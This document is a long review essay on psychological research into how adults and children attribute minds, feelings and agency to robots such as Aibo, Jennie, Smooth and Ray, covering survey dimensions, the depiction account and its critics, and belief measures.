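Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, objected that agency and experience describe how people compare beings, not how they divide up mental life. In the 2007 survey, one respondent might consider only joy and another only pain. If both ranked the baby above the robot, joy and pain would fall on the same dimension, although neither respondent had considered whether the two are related.

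The researchers therefore asked each participant to rate a single being on 40 capacities, from 0 for "not at all capable" to 6 for "highly capable". In the first study, 200 people rated a beetle and 205 rated a robot. The researchers chose these two because people disagree about what they are capable of. Everyone thinks an adult human can feel pain and remember things, so ratings of adults reveal little about which capacities people connect. But if the people who think a beetle feels pain are also the ones who think it feels fear, they probably see pain and fear as related. A second study repeated the first, and a third showed participants the beetle and the robot side by side. In a fourth, 431 people each rated one of 21 beings and objects, from a stapler to an adult human.

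All four studies produced the same three clusters. Weisman and colleagues call them body, heart and mind:

- Body covers hunger, pain, tiredness and fear, and also free will.
- Heart covers pride, guilt and embarrassment, as well as telling right from wrong and exercising self-restraint.
- Mind covers seeing, hearing, remembering, recognising someone and working towards a goal.

Each cluster mixes experience with agency. Participants agreed quite strongly that a robot can see things and sense temperatures, which are experiences in a broad sense, but denied that it has free will or can tell right from wrong, which belong to agency. Summarising these ratings as "some agency, no experience" hides this pattern. An owner could consistently think that her robot dog sees her, recognises her and remembers where its charger is, but that it is never hungry or ashamed.

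Weisman and colleagues also repeated the 2007 survey with its original method and again found two dimensions. They found two even when they applied that method to their own 40 capacities. This is good evidence that the number of dimensions depends on how people are asked. They suggest that people may use both schemes, one to sort beings and the other to make sense of a particular mind.

However, their own studies partly share the problem they identified, because they analysed the ratings of beetles and robots together. In the first study, "doing computations" had a loading of −0.73 on the body cluster, meaning that higher ratings for hunger and pain went with lower ratings for computation. People probably attributed hunger to the beetle and computation to the robot, rather than thinking that one capacity interferes with the other. If so, part of the body cluster is just the difference between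 an animal and a machine. The loading was weaker, at −0.40, in the fourth study, which included a wider range of beings.

Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, found other weaknesses in the 2007 list. It included no questions about perception, and its agency dimension combined planning with things that are less obviously agency, such as memory and recognising emotions. With longer and more varied lists, Malle repeatedly found three dimensions. Affect covers bodily feelings and emotions. Moral and mental regulation covers values, planning and choosing, and reality interaction covers perceiving, learning, communicating and acting. Some capacities change company from one scheme to another:

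| Capacity | Gray and colleagues | Weisman and colleagues | Malle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling pain | Experience | Body | Affect |
| Remembering | Agency | Mind | Reality interaction |
| Planning or working towards a goal | Agency | Mind | Moral and mental regulation |
| Telling right from wrong | Agency | Heart | Moral and mental regulation |
| Seeing | Not asked | Mind | Reality interaction |

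Malle's three dimensions correspond fairly closely to body, heart and mind, and part of the disagreement is about labels. Malle points out that almost half of the main items in the "body" cluster are basic emotions such as fear and anger, so "body" is a misleading name.

The number of dimensions also changes with the question. When Malle asked people which capacities they would want a home or military robot to have, their answers formed five dimensions. Pleasant and sociable feelings were separate from unpleasant ones, and moral thinking was separate from understanding other people. The first split makes sense because a buyer may want a robot that can be grateful but not one that can be stressed, whereas people describing an existing creature usually assume that if it can feel happy, it can also suffer.

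The choice of five dimensions involved some judgement. One common test shuffles the answers many times and keeps only the dimensions that are stronger than those found in the shuffled data. For the wanted capacities it kept three, but Malle could not interpret those three and could interpret five. Other researchers have argued for a single dimension. All three schemes in the table show that people separate feeling pain from remembering, which matters more for robot dogs than the exact number of dimensions. People can therefore rate a robot highly on recognising its owner without rating it highly on missing its owner.

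### Ratings of real and fictional robots

Kismet was the only robot in the 2007 survey. In *Mind the Robot!*, Jacobs, Gazzaz and Kingstone (2022) asked people to rate the agency and experience of 24 characters, including humans, animals, objects and a wide range of real and fictional robots. Participants rated the robots as a group below humans on both dimensions, but ratings differed significantly between robots, even when the fictional ones were excluded. Kismet's rating is therefore a poor guide to how people will rate Aibo or Paro.

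Another reason to treat fictional robots separately is that people who rate them may only be reporting the plot correctly. A viewer who sees a film robot grieve for its maker might rate it high on experience, but give a real robot with the same body a score near zero. Ratings of fictional robots show that people can easily imagine a machine with feelings, but they don't show that people believe one exists.

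Ratings also varied with participants' age, and Jacobs, Gazzaz and Kingstone suggest that there may be a generational shift towards accepting that robots can do things and feel. Alternatively, people may become more sceptical about machines as they get older, in which case today's young adults will give lower ratings in thirty years. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would need to put the same questions to new groups of twenty-year-olds over several decades, or follow the same people as they age.

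*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) summarises that study's ratings of eight real machines. The Roomba vacuum cleaner was rated lowest in experience, and Beam, which is used for video calls, lowest in agency. Sophia and Atlas, two robots with human shapes, were rated highest. All eight were rated as having more agency but less experience than a human fetus, and less agency than a frog. Fifteen years earlier, Kismet had apparently ranked above a chimpanzee. The two studies used different robots, so comparing their rankings is risky and doesn't show that people's opinion of robots fell.

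### Jennie and the ant

Ladak and colleagues also ran their own larger survey, which included Jennie, Tombot's robot puppy. Their 975 participants matched the US population by age, sex and ethnicity. The survey covered 26 entities, 14 of them AI systems or robots, and each participant saw 13. Participants answered two questions about agency (making plans and exercising self-control) and two about experience (feeling pain and feeling pleasure), on scales from 0 to 100.

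Jennie, a robot puppy, had the highest experience score of the 14 AIs, at 16.87. The Roomba had the lowest, at 4.86, barely above a dinner plate at 3.64. An adult human scored 96.93. Jennie scored clearly higher than a plate, a rock or a hard drive, and slightly higher than a river, but far below every animal on the list, including the ant, and slightly below a corporation. Its score was also far from the cat's, though the two should have been close if people generally believed that a robot puppy had the feelings of a puppy.

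The order was quite different for agency. Jennie scored lowest of the AIs, at 21.85, only a little above a hard drive. A rock scored 4.01 and an adult 93.72. Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game *Diplomacy*, scored highest of the AIs, at 39.42.

The abstract places the AIs between inanimate objects and ants on agency, but the animal nearest to them was the chicken, which scored lowest of the animals. Several AIs, including Sophia and Cicero, were statistically indistinguishable from it. Cicero's score was also indistinguishable from a human toddler's, though well below the ant's. Participants apparently thought that ants plan and control themselves better than toddlers do. The descriptions may have encouraged this, because they mentioned that ants build nests and defend their colony, but only that toddlers walk, talk in simple sentences, explore and socialise. Toddlers also plan,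 for example when they drag a chair to the kitchen counter to reach a biscuit. Calling Cicero "child-like" because it matched the toddler on agency would be misleading, since participants rated humans, including toddlers, very high on experience.

Jennie scored higher on experience and lower on agency than Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot that inspects industrial sites. Both differences were of medium size. Ladak and colleagues think Jennie's lifelike appearance and social purpose may both have contributed. The survey can't separate the two effects, because Jennie has fur and keeps people company, and Spot differs in both respects. Testing a robot that looked like Jennie but guarded warehouses would help to separate them.

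Participants were more willing to protect Jennie than to attribute feelings to it. Jennie again scored highest of the AIs on moral patiency, which combined how wrong it would be to harm something with how much moral concern it deserves. Its score of 35.92 was below the ant's but about twice its own score for experience. The river, which scored very low on experience and high on moral patiency, is an even clearer example of something people want to protect but don't think can feel. In a further analysis, Ladak and colleagues found that concern about damaging somebody's property was unlikely to explain the result for Jennie. Judging by these figures, most people probably don't believe that robots suffer, but Darling's argument for protecting lifelike robots doesn't require them to.

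No participant could have had a Jennie at home, because Tombot had not yet delivered any. They judged the robot from a picture and two sentences, one calling it a "robotic puppy" and the other mentioning its realistic movements and facial expressions. Someone who has spent a month with the robot might rate it higher, or lower once its routines are familiar. A 2023 study of ChatGPT, a different kind of AI, provides some evidence that contact matters. Jacobs and two colleagues found that participants rated ChatGPT's agency and experience higher after seeing its answers to just three prompts.

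### Whether people think any AI can feel

Other surveys ask about AI in general, which includes chatbots as well as robots. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, questioned 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024. Their definition of subjective experience was broad, and covered seeing and hearing as well as feeling pleasure or pain. The median answers were:

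| Chance that an AI system with subjective experience exists | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| In 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Never | 10% | 25% |

The two groups' answers were surprisingly close, although the public was more inclined to think it will never happen. Opinions also varied more than the medians suggest. For 2024, researchers' average answer was about 12 percent, far above the median of 1 percent, so a minority must have thought it much more likely.

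Some respondents instead had to name the year by which the chance would reach a given level. The public's median year for a 90 percent chance was 2075, whereas those who estimated the chance by 2100 gave a median of only 60 percent. People who had to name a year could not answer "never", which may have made their forecasts too early. Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference in median forecasts between the two question forms after fitting a full curve to each person's answers, but the raw figures differ enough that quoting any one of them alone could mislead.

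Respondents tended to agree that an AI system with subjective experience should be respected, protected by law and cared for like a pet. They were much less willing to give it civil and political rights, such as the vote. In this respect at least, people seem to find it natural to treat a feeling machine like a dog.

Pauketat, Ladak, Manoli and a colleague (2024) reported the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey, which collected 3,500 responses from US adults in 2021 and 2023. Ten percent of people thought ChatGPT was sentient, and 20 percent thought that at least some existing AI was. These results are compatible with the public's median estimate of 5 percent in 2024, because the median will be low if a fifth of people are fairly sure and most of the others put the chance near zero. People expressed more moral concern for humanlike robots than for animal-like ones, and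 least for video game characters. Jennie's high score suggests that a photograph of a particular puppy may move people more than the phrase "animal-like robot".

Both of these surveys predate the AI models of 2025 and 2026, so opinion may have changed. *Artificial minds and real beliefs* (2025), a doctoral thesis by Jacobs, reports eleven experiments from 2020 to 2024, in which people attributed both agency and experience to a wide range of robots and AI systems. Lonelier people attributed more experience, but not more agency, to language models, and the effect depended on how much they had used such models before. If the same is true of robots, the people most likely to receive a companion robot may also be the most ready to think that it feels something, and surveys of the general public would underestimate how much experience they attribute to it.

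### What a questionnaire can show about belief

Researchers still have no standard questionnaire for measuring how far people attribute minds to robots. A 2024 critical review screened 501 papers, of which only 11 met its criteria. It found that the questionnaires in those 11 papers seldom measure mind attribution separately. They usually treat it as one part of a general tendency to anthropomorphise, but people can anthropomorphise a robot without thinking it has a mind. For example, a man may say that his robot dog has a cheeky face and still believe it has no mind. The review also found no agreement on what mind attribution is or which dimensions it has.

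Short questionnaires can also miss abilities that people do attribute. Ladak and colleagues asked only two questions per topic so that participants would not tire of rating 13 entities. Their agency questions covered planning and self-control, but not seeing, remembering or recognising people, the abilities that Weisman's participants most readily accepted in robots. Jennie's low agency score therefore shows only that people think the robot puppy has little ability to plan or control itself, and they may still think it can tell who is stroking it.

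Respondents may also understand a question differently from the person who wrote it. "Holding beliefs" fell into Weisman's heart cluster, alongside guilt and pride, though a philosopher would have expected it to go with memory and reasoning. Weisman and colleagues suspect that participants were thinking of moral or personal convictions. Someone could therefore give a robot a low score on that item while accepting that it "believes", in Dennett's sense, that its owner is in the kitchen.

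The form of the answer could also affect ratings of minds. Jacobs found that people preferred human art to AI art more strongly when they had to choose between the two than when they scored each separately. A person who has to choose between Kismet and a baby will pick the baby for almost any feeling, so we can't tell from her choice whether she thinks Kismet feels a little or not at all. Separate scores avoid this problem, but they require each respondent to decide what 50 out of 100 means.

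Averages also don't show how answers were distributed. Jennie's average of 16.87 for experience could mean that nearly everyone gave it about 17, vaguely suspecting that robot puppies have faint feelings. It could also mean that people were split between firm believers and firm sceptics, with about one in six giving it 100 and everyone else giving it zero. Survey reports could easily include the share of people who answered zero, which would often be more informative than the average for questions about robots' feelings.

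Even one person's score is hard to interpret. Someone who gives Jennie 17 out of 100 for the capacity to feel pain may think that Jennie feels pain weakly, or that there is a 17 percent chance it feels pain as a real puppy does. They may also be sure that it feels nothing but find it unkind to give a puppy zero, or be playing along with the idea that it is a puppy. In Ladak's survey, people's answers about pain and pleasure agreed almost perfectly, so they were evidently not answering at random, but any of these ways of answering would produce the same consistency. Asking separately how strong the feeling is and how likely it is to exist would at least distinguish the first two interpretations.

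## Experiments on whether adults believe in the robot minds they describe

A survey respondent who gives a robot puppy 17 out of 100 for feeling pain may only be playing along, and so may people who meet robots face to face. In Denmark, a robot called Smooth, carrying glasses of water on its back, drove up to three adults and offered them a drink. A woman took a glass, and when the robot said "Cheers!" she raised it, said "Cheers" and laughed. Then, still smiling at the robot, she tilted her head towards her companions and spoke to them in Danish, which the robot hadn't used.

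In *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, Clark and Fischer (2023) point out that this would be very impolite in front of a person. People know that a social robot is a machine, but talk to it and feel for it as if it were a person or a pet. Clark and Fischer call this the social artifact puzzle.

According to an older theory, the media equation, people respond socially to computers and robots automatically and without noticing. In an experiment by Nass, Moon and Green, a computer taught people facts in a male or a female voice. People thought the computer knew more about technology than about romance if its voice was male, and the opposite if it was female. The theory fits the woman with the glass, but not the two men with her. One walked round the robot to see what it was carrying, and the other stood back and watched it out of the corner of his eye.

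### The depiction account

Clark, a psychologist, and Fischer, who studies how people talk to machines, propose that people treat a social robot as a depiction of a character, much as they treat a puppet. They explain the idea with Michelangelo's *David*. A visitor can point at it and say that it is marble from Carrara, that it is a statue of David, or that it is David preparing to kill Goliath. All three remarks are correct, because each is about a different layer. A robot dog has the same layers:

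| Layer | *David* | Aibo |
|---|---|---|
| Physical object | A block of marble | Plastic, motors and a battery |
| Depiction | The marble seen as a statue of a man | The machine seen as a model of a dog |
| Character | The biblical David | A dog called Aibo |

Some features of a statue or robot correspond to features of the character it depicts. The marble hand stands for David's hand, and when Aibo's battery runs out, the dog it depicts stops moving too. But people ignore many other features of the object. Nobody concludes from the statue that David was five metres tall. The woman who returned Smooth's toast ignored the fact that it has no arms and could not have raised a glass.

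A play or a film takes its audience to an imagined place, whereas a puppet or a robot brings a character into the room, so some of the interaction is real. If a man kicks a football back and forth with Honda's humanoid robot Asimo, the ball really moves, although the character he is playing with does not exist. He has to engage with the character while remaining aware of the machine. Similarly, theatregoers at *Hamlet* are horrified by the killing of Polonius but don't call an ambulance. On this account, the woman in Denmark did not contradict herself when she drank with the character and then talked past the machine.

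People can also decline to pretend. In one of Fischer's studies, participants told Aibo how to follow a complicated route. The robot first greeted them and asked how they were. One participant laughed, said she was good and asked how it was. Another paused for two seconds and told it to go straight. Fischer calls people who respond like the first participant players and those who respond like the second non-players, and found that players were more likely to use complete sentences and to call the robot "he" or "she". In other trials, 78 percent of people returned Smooth's greeting in the lobby of a Danish concert hall, but only 40 percent returned a greeting from a robotic wheelchair in a laboratory. The two trials differed in too many ways to show why more people responded to Smooth.

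The account also covers feelings. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues showed adults a video of a man either feeding and stroking Pleo, a small robot dinosaur, or punching it, choking it and banging its head on a table. People who saw the violent video were more physically aroused, and afterwards reported more pity for Pleo and more anger at the man. Clark and Fischer compare these viewers with 150 students who watched a clip of a bereaved mother from the film *Steel Magnolias*, about a fifth of whom cried. The students were sad for the mother, not the actress, and the viewers likewise pitied the dinosaur that Pleo depicts.

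Clark and Fischer reason that people feel pity only for sentient beings, so the viewers must have pitied the character and not the machine. This assumes the viewers were sure the machine was inert. A viewer who half suspected that Pleo could be hurt would also feel pity, and measuring arousal can't show whether a viewer's pity was for the character or the machine.

### Whether people are really pretending

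Several other researchers, in commentaries published with the article, denied that people are pretending. Eng and colleagues compare meeting a robot with visiting a haunted house. Visitors know that the werewolf is an actor, but this matters very little while he is chasing them down a dark corridor. They also cite an experiment in which Bartneck and a colleague told participants to switch off a robotic cat they had been interacting with, and explained that this would wipe its memories and personality. The cat asked, "You are not really going to switch me off, are you?" Some participants apologised to it and explained that they had to switch it off.

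In their reply, *On depicting social agents*, Clark and Fischer (2023) argue that anyone who says people see a robot "as" a real agent admits that it isn't one. This is true but irrelevant, because Eng and colleagues were describing what people take the robot to be. A visitor to a wax museum can mistake a wax guard for a real one and sincerely ask it for directions. The robotic cat is better evidence for Clark and Fischer than their argument about the word "as", since someone who was playing along would apologise to it too.

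Apologising to a robot takes little effort, so making a sacrifice for one would be stronger evidence that someone believes in its mind. The philosophers Blatter and Weber-Guskar raise this point in their commentary, noting that emotions about fiction rarely lead to action. People frightened by *The Shining* tense up in their seats but don't run out of the cinema. Clark and Fischer imagined a woman who sees a forklift truck injure a man and then sees one damage the robot Asimo. They expected her to rush to the man but take her time reporting the damage to the robot. Blatter and Weber-Guskar reply that this is a guess, and cite reports of soldiers who risked their lives to save the robots they worked with and of others who held a funeral for a mine-disposal robot. They don't reject the depiction account, but suggest that people may keep the layers apart in thought and still confuse them in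 feeling, especially when the robot is in the same room.

Clark and Fischer reply that an emotion is real whatever causes it, and that fiction does sometimes make people act. Clark, for example, sometimes yells "Watch out!" at the characters in crime films he watches at home. But yelling at a television is much easier than running into gunfire, as soldiers have reportedly done to save robots. Those reports are not strong evidence either, since a robot that finds mines is worth saving for its usefulness alone. An experiment in which people had to give up money or time to spare a useless robot would be a fairer test.

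### Anthropomorphism without a character

Petersen and Almor, in *Anthropomorphism, not depiction, explains interaction with social robots* (2023), argue that the depiction account is unnecessary because people behave the same way towards things that depict nothing. A driver may beg or scold a car that won't start, though nobody designed the car to represent a character. They think more general mental processes explain both cases, and they find it implausible that humans evolved a special process for depictions.

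Clark and Fischer answer that the driver isn't interacting with the car socially, because the car just sits there. A social robot takes turns with a person, so the two can do something together, such as hand over a glass of water. They add that the driver can imagine anything he likes about his car, whereas someone who looks at *David* tries to see what Michelangelo intended. Anthropomorphism alone would not be enough for the woman in Denmark to understand that Smooth was proposing a toast.

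This is a good reason to think that people use what they know about depictions when a robot has a clear role, but it doesn't show that they need a depicted character before they attribute a mind. Blatter and Weber-Guskar mention owners who feel grateful to their Roomba, which its makers designed to clean floors, not to portray a character. Both explanations could be right about the same person, who might scold a vacuum cleaner and also play with Aibo as if it were a puppy.

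Bigman and colleagues defend another simple explanation, that people attribute human traits to robots by the same processes they use with one another. These attributions change from moment to moment with people's goals and what they notice, which could explain why the woman changed her manner so quickly. They concede that this explanation doesn't account for why people sometimes seem to suspend their disbelief on purpose.

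### Robots as a category of their own

Förster, Broz and Neerincx object that a robot dog doesn't have to be a depiction of a dog. They argue that people have an idea, partly from fiction, of what a robot is before they meet one, and that they expect a robot dog to be a different kind of thing from a dog. On this view, people find out what a robot dog can do by interacting with it.

Their main example is a man who taught the names of shapes to Deechee, a childlike humanoid robot. The researchers had told him to talk to it as if it were a two-year-old. At first he did, and when he held up a heart, he told the robot that it didn't like the shape and asked whether it wanted to see the heart upside down. During his second session he switched to single words, because he had formed a theory about how the robot's learning program worked and wanted to help it. He kept this up until the fifth session,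 when Deechee began to say "done" at the wrong moments. He told it not to say that, and soon afterwards explained that he was the one who said "well done".

Förster and colleagues think that the conversation pulled him into treating Deechee as a being with wants. This is hard to describe as a decision to pretend, since he had planned not to treat it that way. However, this is one man's behaviour, and a person can correct a learner in a full sentence without believing that it wants anything.

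In their reply, Clark and Fischer allow for such lapses. They accept that some responses to depictions are fast and involuntary, like the lurch in the stomach when a camera flies over a mountain ridge on a giant cinema screen. They also say that people absorbed in a story don't have to decide at every sentence to stay absorbed. This makes their account more plausible but harder to test. If people may respond deliberately or automatically, and may join in or refuse, it is hard to name any behaviour that would contradict the account.

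Bartneck makes a similar complaint in his commentary. He says the account has so many concepts, so loosely related, that he can't see how an experiment could test it as a whole. Clark and Fischer reply that their account is a proper theory that fits the evidence and explains things the media equation does not, but they don't describe a result that would lead them to give it up.

The account would be wrong about anyone who sincerely believed, outside any game of pretend, that the robot itself had a mind. Caruana and Cross argue that such belief may be common because a robot's controls are out of sight, whereas a puppet's strings or a ventriloquist beside his dummy make it obvious who is in control. Researchers often exploit this by having a hidden person operate a robot that participants believe is acting by itself. Clark and Fischer agree that people vary in how well they understand robots.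 They insist only that a robot will always be an artifact intended to depict an agent, and that presenting it as anything else would be deception.

### The intentional stance and belief

Some commentators preferred Dennett's explanation, in which people switch between ways of predicting what a thing will do. The woman in Denmark took the intentional stance when she answered Smooth's toast as though the robot wished her well, and she could easily drop that stance a moment later. Because a stance is a method of prediction, she could switch without contradicting herself.

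Clark and Fischer see merit in this and try to incorporate it into their account. They apply the intentional stance to the character and the design stance to the physical robot. They still object that people must also work out which mental states the makers intended the character to have. That matters for a puppet show, but a person can predict whether a robot dog is about to walk under her feet without asking what Sony intended.

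Dennett's idea doesn't tell us whether people believe that a robot's wishes are real. The philosopher Edoardo Datteri has proposed studying this directly. He calls an ordinary person's belief about whether a robot's mental states are real a folk-ontological stance, and he lists several. Suppose an owner says that her robot dog missed her:

| Stance | What the owner believes |
|---|---|
| Realism | The robot really missed her. |
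| Eliminativism | The robot has no mental states, so it did not miss her. |
| Reductionism | Her remark is true because of something that isn't mental, such as a number that rose in the program. |
| Fictionalism | The dog missed her within a story, as Donald Duck can be angry within a cartoon. |
| Agnosticism | She has no settled belief about it. |

Fictionalism is closest to the depiction account. The owner might also be an instrumentalist, who supposes that the dog missed her because that supposition helps her predict that it will follow her around. Datteri treats instrumentalism separately, since it is a policy the owner adopts and not a belief she holds. People can accept a claim for the sake of argument and drop it when they like, but they can't choose their beliefs this way.

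Datteri also wants to reserve the word "attribute" for people who believe what they say. By his definition, an owner who says "she missed me" as a joke has attributed nothing. Most experimenters use the word more loosely and count what people say or do, which is one reason their results are hard to compare.

### A pilot study of 66 adults

Datteri and three colleagues have begun to measure these stances. In *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026) gave a questionnaire in Swedish to 67 adults aged 18 to 60 and excluded one who failed an attention check. They reduced Datteri's list to three positions. Participants chose the position closest to their view of today's robots, then chose again for robots in principle, including future ones.

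| Thoughts and intentions | Today's robots | Robots in principle |
|---|---|---|
| Robots have them, or can have them | 3 people (4.5%) | 12 people (18.2%) |
| Don't know | 16 people (24.2%) | 20 people (30.3%) |
| Robots lack them, or cannot have them | 47 people (71.2%) | 34 people (51.5%) |

Between the two questions, denial fell and affirmation rose by more than chance would easily produce. People who denied that today's robots think mostly explained that robots are programmed or lack a biological basis or consciousness. Several allowed that a robot could simulate thinking. The few who affirmed that today's robots think said that the answer depends on how one defines thinking. Those who thought robots could have thoughts in principle were less confident (median 2.5 on a five-point scale) than the other two groups (median 4), though this difference could be due to chance.

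Participants then rated 15 statements meant to make them reflect, such as "Insects can think" and "Thinking requires a nervous system". When they answered the question about robots in principle again, 60 of the 66 gave the same answer. Thellman and colleagues take this as a tentative sign that the answers express beliefs rather than positions adopted for convenience. The evidence is weak, because people may have remembered what they chose a few minutes earlier and wanted to be consistent.

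Few participants said that today's robots really have thoughts, which fits the depiction account. But nearly a quarter did not know whether today's robots think, which fits less well, because Clark and Fischer describe people who know that the robot is a machine and pretend otherwise. If the question had allowed only yes or no, these participants would have had to choose one.

Thellman and colleagues present the study as a pilot, and its sample is too small to support firm conclusions. It was a convenience sample with a median age of 27. Even in a random sample of this size, three people out of 66 would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 2 to 13 percent. The three broad positions also do not capture the distinction that matters most for the depiction account, since a fictionalist who plays happily with Aibo and an eliminativist who finds such play silly would both say that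 today's robots lack thoughts.

The wording may also have affected the answers. In the English translation, the word "genuine" appears in the statement that today's robots lack thoughts and intentions, but not in the one affirming that they think. Someone who believes that robots have thoughts of a lesser kind could agree with both. The word doesn't appear in the statements about robots in principle, which might explain part of the difference between the two columns.

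The questions also covered only thoughts and intentions. The researchers avoided the word "mind" because it can refer to feelings as well as agency, so their results don't measure how many people believe that a robot dog feels lonely. Participants gave their views about robots in general, with no robot in front of them.

### Asking people directly and indirectly

Psychologists can also find out without asking whether someone treats a robot as having a mind. In *Theory of Mind in Social Robots*, Banks adapted five tests that researchers use to study how people understand each other, including a false-belief test, a test about white lies, and tests of reading emotion from a face and from a voice. Banks used them to see whether adults would interpret a robot's behaviour through its supposed beliefs and feelings, rather than to assess the adults' own development, as is done with children. The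 study used three robots that differed in how human they looked, and a human for comparison.

People responded to the robots and to the human in much the same way, provided the social cues were similar and easy to interpret. But these responses were not associated with whether people said the robot had a mind. Banks suggests that quick social reactions may compete with people's considered judgement about what robots are.

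A person can work out where a cartoon mouse believes the cheese is, and can see that the mouse is sad, without thinking that a drawing has a mind. Tests of this kind show that people can read a robot's cues and reason about them. If people can do this without believing that the robot has a mind, it is not surprising that the skill and the belief are unrelated, and the two measures don't contradict each other.

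*Mental State Attribution to Robots* (Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke, 2022) reviewed 155 empirical studies and found conflicting results that stem from different kinds of evidence. People's self-reports don't always agree with their non-verbal behaviour or with measurements of their nervous system.

Indirect measures do not necessarily reveal what people really think. People questioned directly may hide a belief that seems foolish, which would make their answers too sceptical, but a brain response to a smiling robot may be a response to the smile. Some indirect measures do depend on belief. Caruana and Cross cite several experiments in which people's behaviour and brain activity changed according to whether they believed that a human was controlling the figure they were interacting with. In such experiments the figure can behave identically in both conditions, so that any difference must come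 from what people believe about it.

### Why half of another group said yes

People can also give very different answers when asked directly whether a robot has a mind. *It feels, therefore it is* (Koban and Banks, 2024) combined six studies in which 967 people watched or interacted with a humanoid robot called Ray. A hidden person controlled Ray, using responses prepared in advance. Participants rated Ray's capacities on seven-point scales and then said whether, from what they had seen and heard, it had a mind. Just under half said it did.

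The share ranged from about 30 to 56 percent across the six studies. (The published table gives 70 percent for the first study, but the accompanying analysis only makes sense if the table's "yes" and "no" figures are swapped.) All are far above the 4.5 percent of Swedish speakers who said that today's robots have thoughts and intentions.

Much of the gap probably comes from the questions. Koban and Banks offered no "don't know" option, so people who were unsure had to answer one way or the other. "A mind" is also vaguer than "thoughts and intentions", and someone might grant a mind to anything that recognises objects and answers questions. Their participants had just seen one robot take part in conversations, tests or moral dilemmas, while a human chose what it did. The Swedish speakers had to think of robots in general and might have pictured factory arms and vacuum cleaners. Since the two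 groups also came from different countries, nobody can say how much each difference contributed.

Koban and Banks wanted to know which perceived capacities go with saying that a robot has a mind. They used the three dimensions that Malle had found, and expressed the results as odds ratios:

| Rated capacity | Odds ratio for one more point |
|---|---|
| Feeling emotions and sensations | 1.76 |
| Perceiving, communicating and acting | 1.40 |
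| Moral and social thinking | 1.08 (not significant) |

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen. If someone has a 50 percent chance of saying that Ray has a mind, the odds are 1. If she rated its capacity to feel one point higher, with her other ratings unchanged, the odds would be 1.76, a probability of about 64 percent. If she rated it two points higher, the probability would be about 76 percent. One more point for perceiving and acting, instead of feeling, would raise the probability to only 58 percent.

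Ray's average scores across the six studies ranged from 4.6 to 5.5 for perceiving and acting, and from 2.6 to 3.7 for feeling. People readily agreed that the robot could sense and do things, but this was only weakly related to whether they said it had a mind. The minority who thought it might feel were most inclined to say it had one. An owner who is impressed that her robot dog recognises her may still not say it has a mind unless she thinks it is glad to see her.

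The studies can't show whether people see feeling in a robot and then conclude that it has a mind, or decide that it has a mind and then raise their ratings of its feelings to match. The link between the two judgements was also too weak to be reliable in one of the six studies, which had only 76 participants.

### What leads adults to attribute more

According to the 2022 review by Thellman and colleagues, people tend to attribute mental states least to computers, more to robots and most to humans. This order seems to depend on whether the machine interacts socially. Other factors listed in the review include the robot's appearance, behaviour and identity, and the person's age and motivation.

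A robot's behaviour can affect how people judge it even when its body stays the same. Chidambaram, Chiang and Mutlu gave a robot various combinations of cues, including gaze, gestures, facial expressions and tone of voice. In general, the more cues it used, the more competent people judged it to be and the more often they followed its advice. Fischer found that people expected a robot to understand more kinds of complicated sentence if it produced more of them itself, which is reasonable to expect of a person but often wrong for a robot.

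Yam and colleagues found that people were more likely to act spitefully towards a robot supervisor that gave them negative feedback if the robot looked more human. Eng and colleagues argue that nobody retaliates against a mere depiction. But people shout at pantomime villains, and spite towards a robot might also be aimed at whoever put it in charge.

A robot's physical presence also seems to matter. Blatter and Weber-Guskar cite experiments in which people showed more empathy towards a robot in the room than towards a simulated one, and trusted it more than one on a screen. Many researchers show participants a video or a photograph because this is cheaper, and their results may understate how strongly people respond to a robot that sits on their lap.

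People can respond differently to the same robot depending on what they hear about it. Yam and colleagues found that guests at a hotel staffed entirely by robots liked the robots more, and forgave poor service more readily, when they perceived the robots as more able to feel. Reducing this perceived capacity made humanoid robots less uncanny. A maker could therefore have commercial reasons to suggest that its robot puppy has feelings, but to avoid suggesting this about a robot that looks like a person.

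Furlough, Stokes and Gillan found that when a robot was described as autonomous, people held it nearly as responsible for what it did as they would a human. Franklin and colleagues, who cite this result in their commentary on Clark and Fischer, point out that people can blame a robot and its maker at the same time. On the depiction account, blaming the robot would be part of the pretence, and only the maker would be responsible for the damage. Franklin and colleagues think this explanation works for a ventriloquist's dummy, but less well for a robot that has learned to do things its makers did not foresee.

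The effect of a description may also wear off. The man who taught Deechee began by speaking to it as if it were a small child, as the researchers had asked, but stopped in his second session once he had his own ideas about how it worked. An experiment that introduces a robot as a puppy and questions people ten minutes later would miss this kind of change.

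## Studies of how children judge robot minds

Adults usually tell researchers that robots cannot feel, but many children say that robots can, even though children learn early how animals differ from objects. In *Behaving as or behaving as if?*, Severson and Carlson (2010) cite experiments in which two-year-olds were surprised to see an object move by itself. Three-year-olds know that animals breathe, grow and can have feelings, and that objects do not. A robot dog is hard for them to classify because it runs on a battery, like a toy car, but comes when they call.

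### Aibo beside a live dog

In *Children's behavior toward and understanding of robotic and living dogs*, Melson, Kahn and colleagues (2009) let 72 children aged 7 to 15 play with Aibo, a robot dog, and with a living Australian Shepherd. *What do children make of robot dogs?* (Jarrett, 2009) describes the robot as the most advanced of its time. It could walk after a pink ball and kick it, offer its paw, and show pleasure or displeasure with lights. The researchers filmed the children and asked them about each dog's body (does it eat?), mind (can it feel happy?) and social life (does it like you?). They also asked whether it was all right to hit the dog.

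More children attributed a body, a mind, a social life and moral standing to the live dog than to Aibo, but the difference was sometimes small. Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) report in *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* that on the moral questions, 86 percent granted standing to the live dog and 76 percent to Aibo. According to Severson and Carlson, only 21 percent of the children said Aibo was alive, but 74 percent said it could have feelings, 83 percent said it could be their friend, and 90 percent said it would be wrong to destroy it. At least half of the children must therefore have thought Aibo could have feelings without thinking it was alive.

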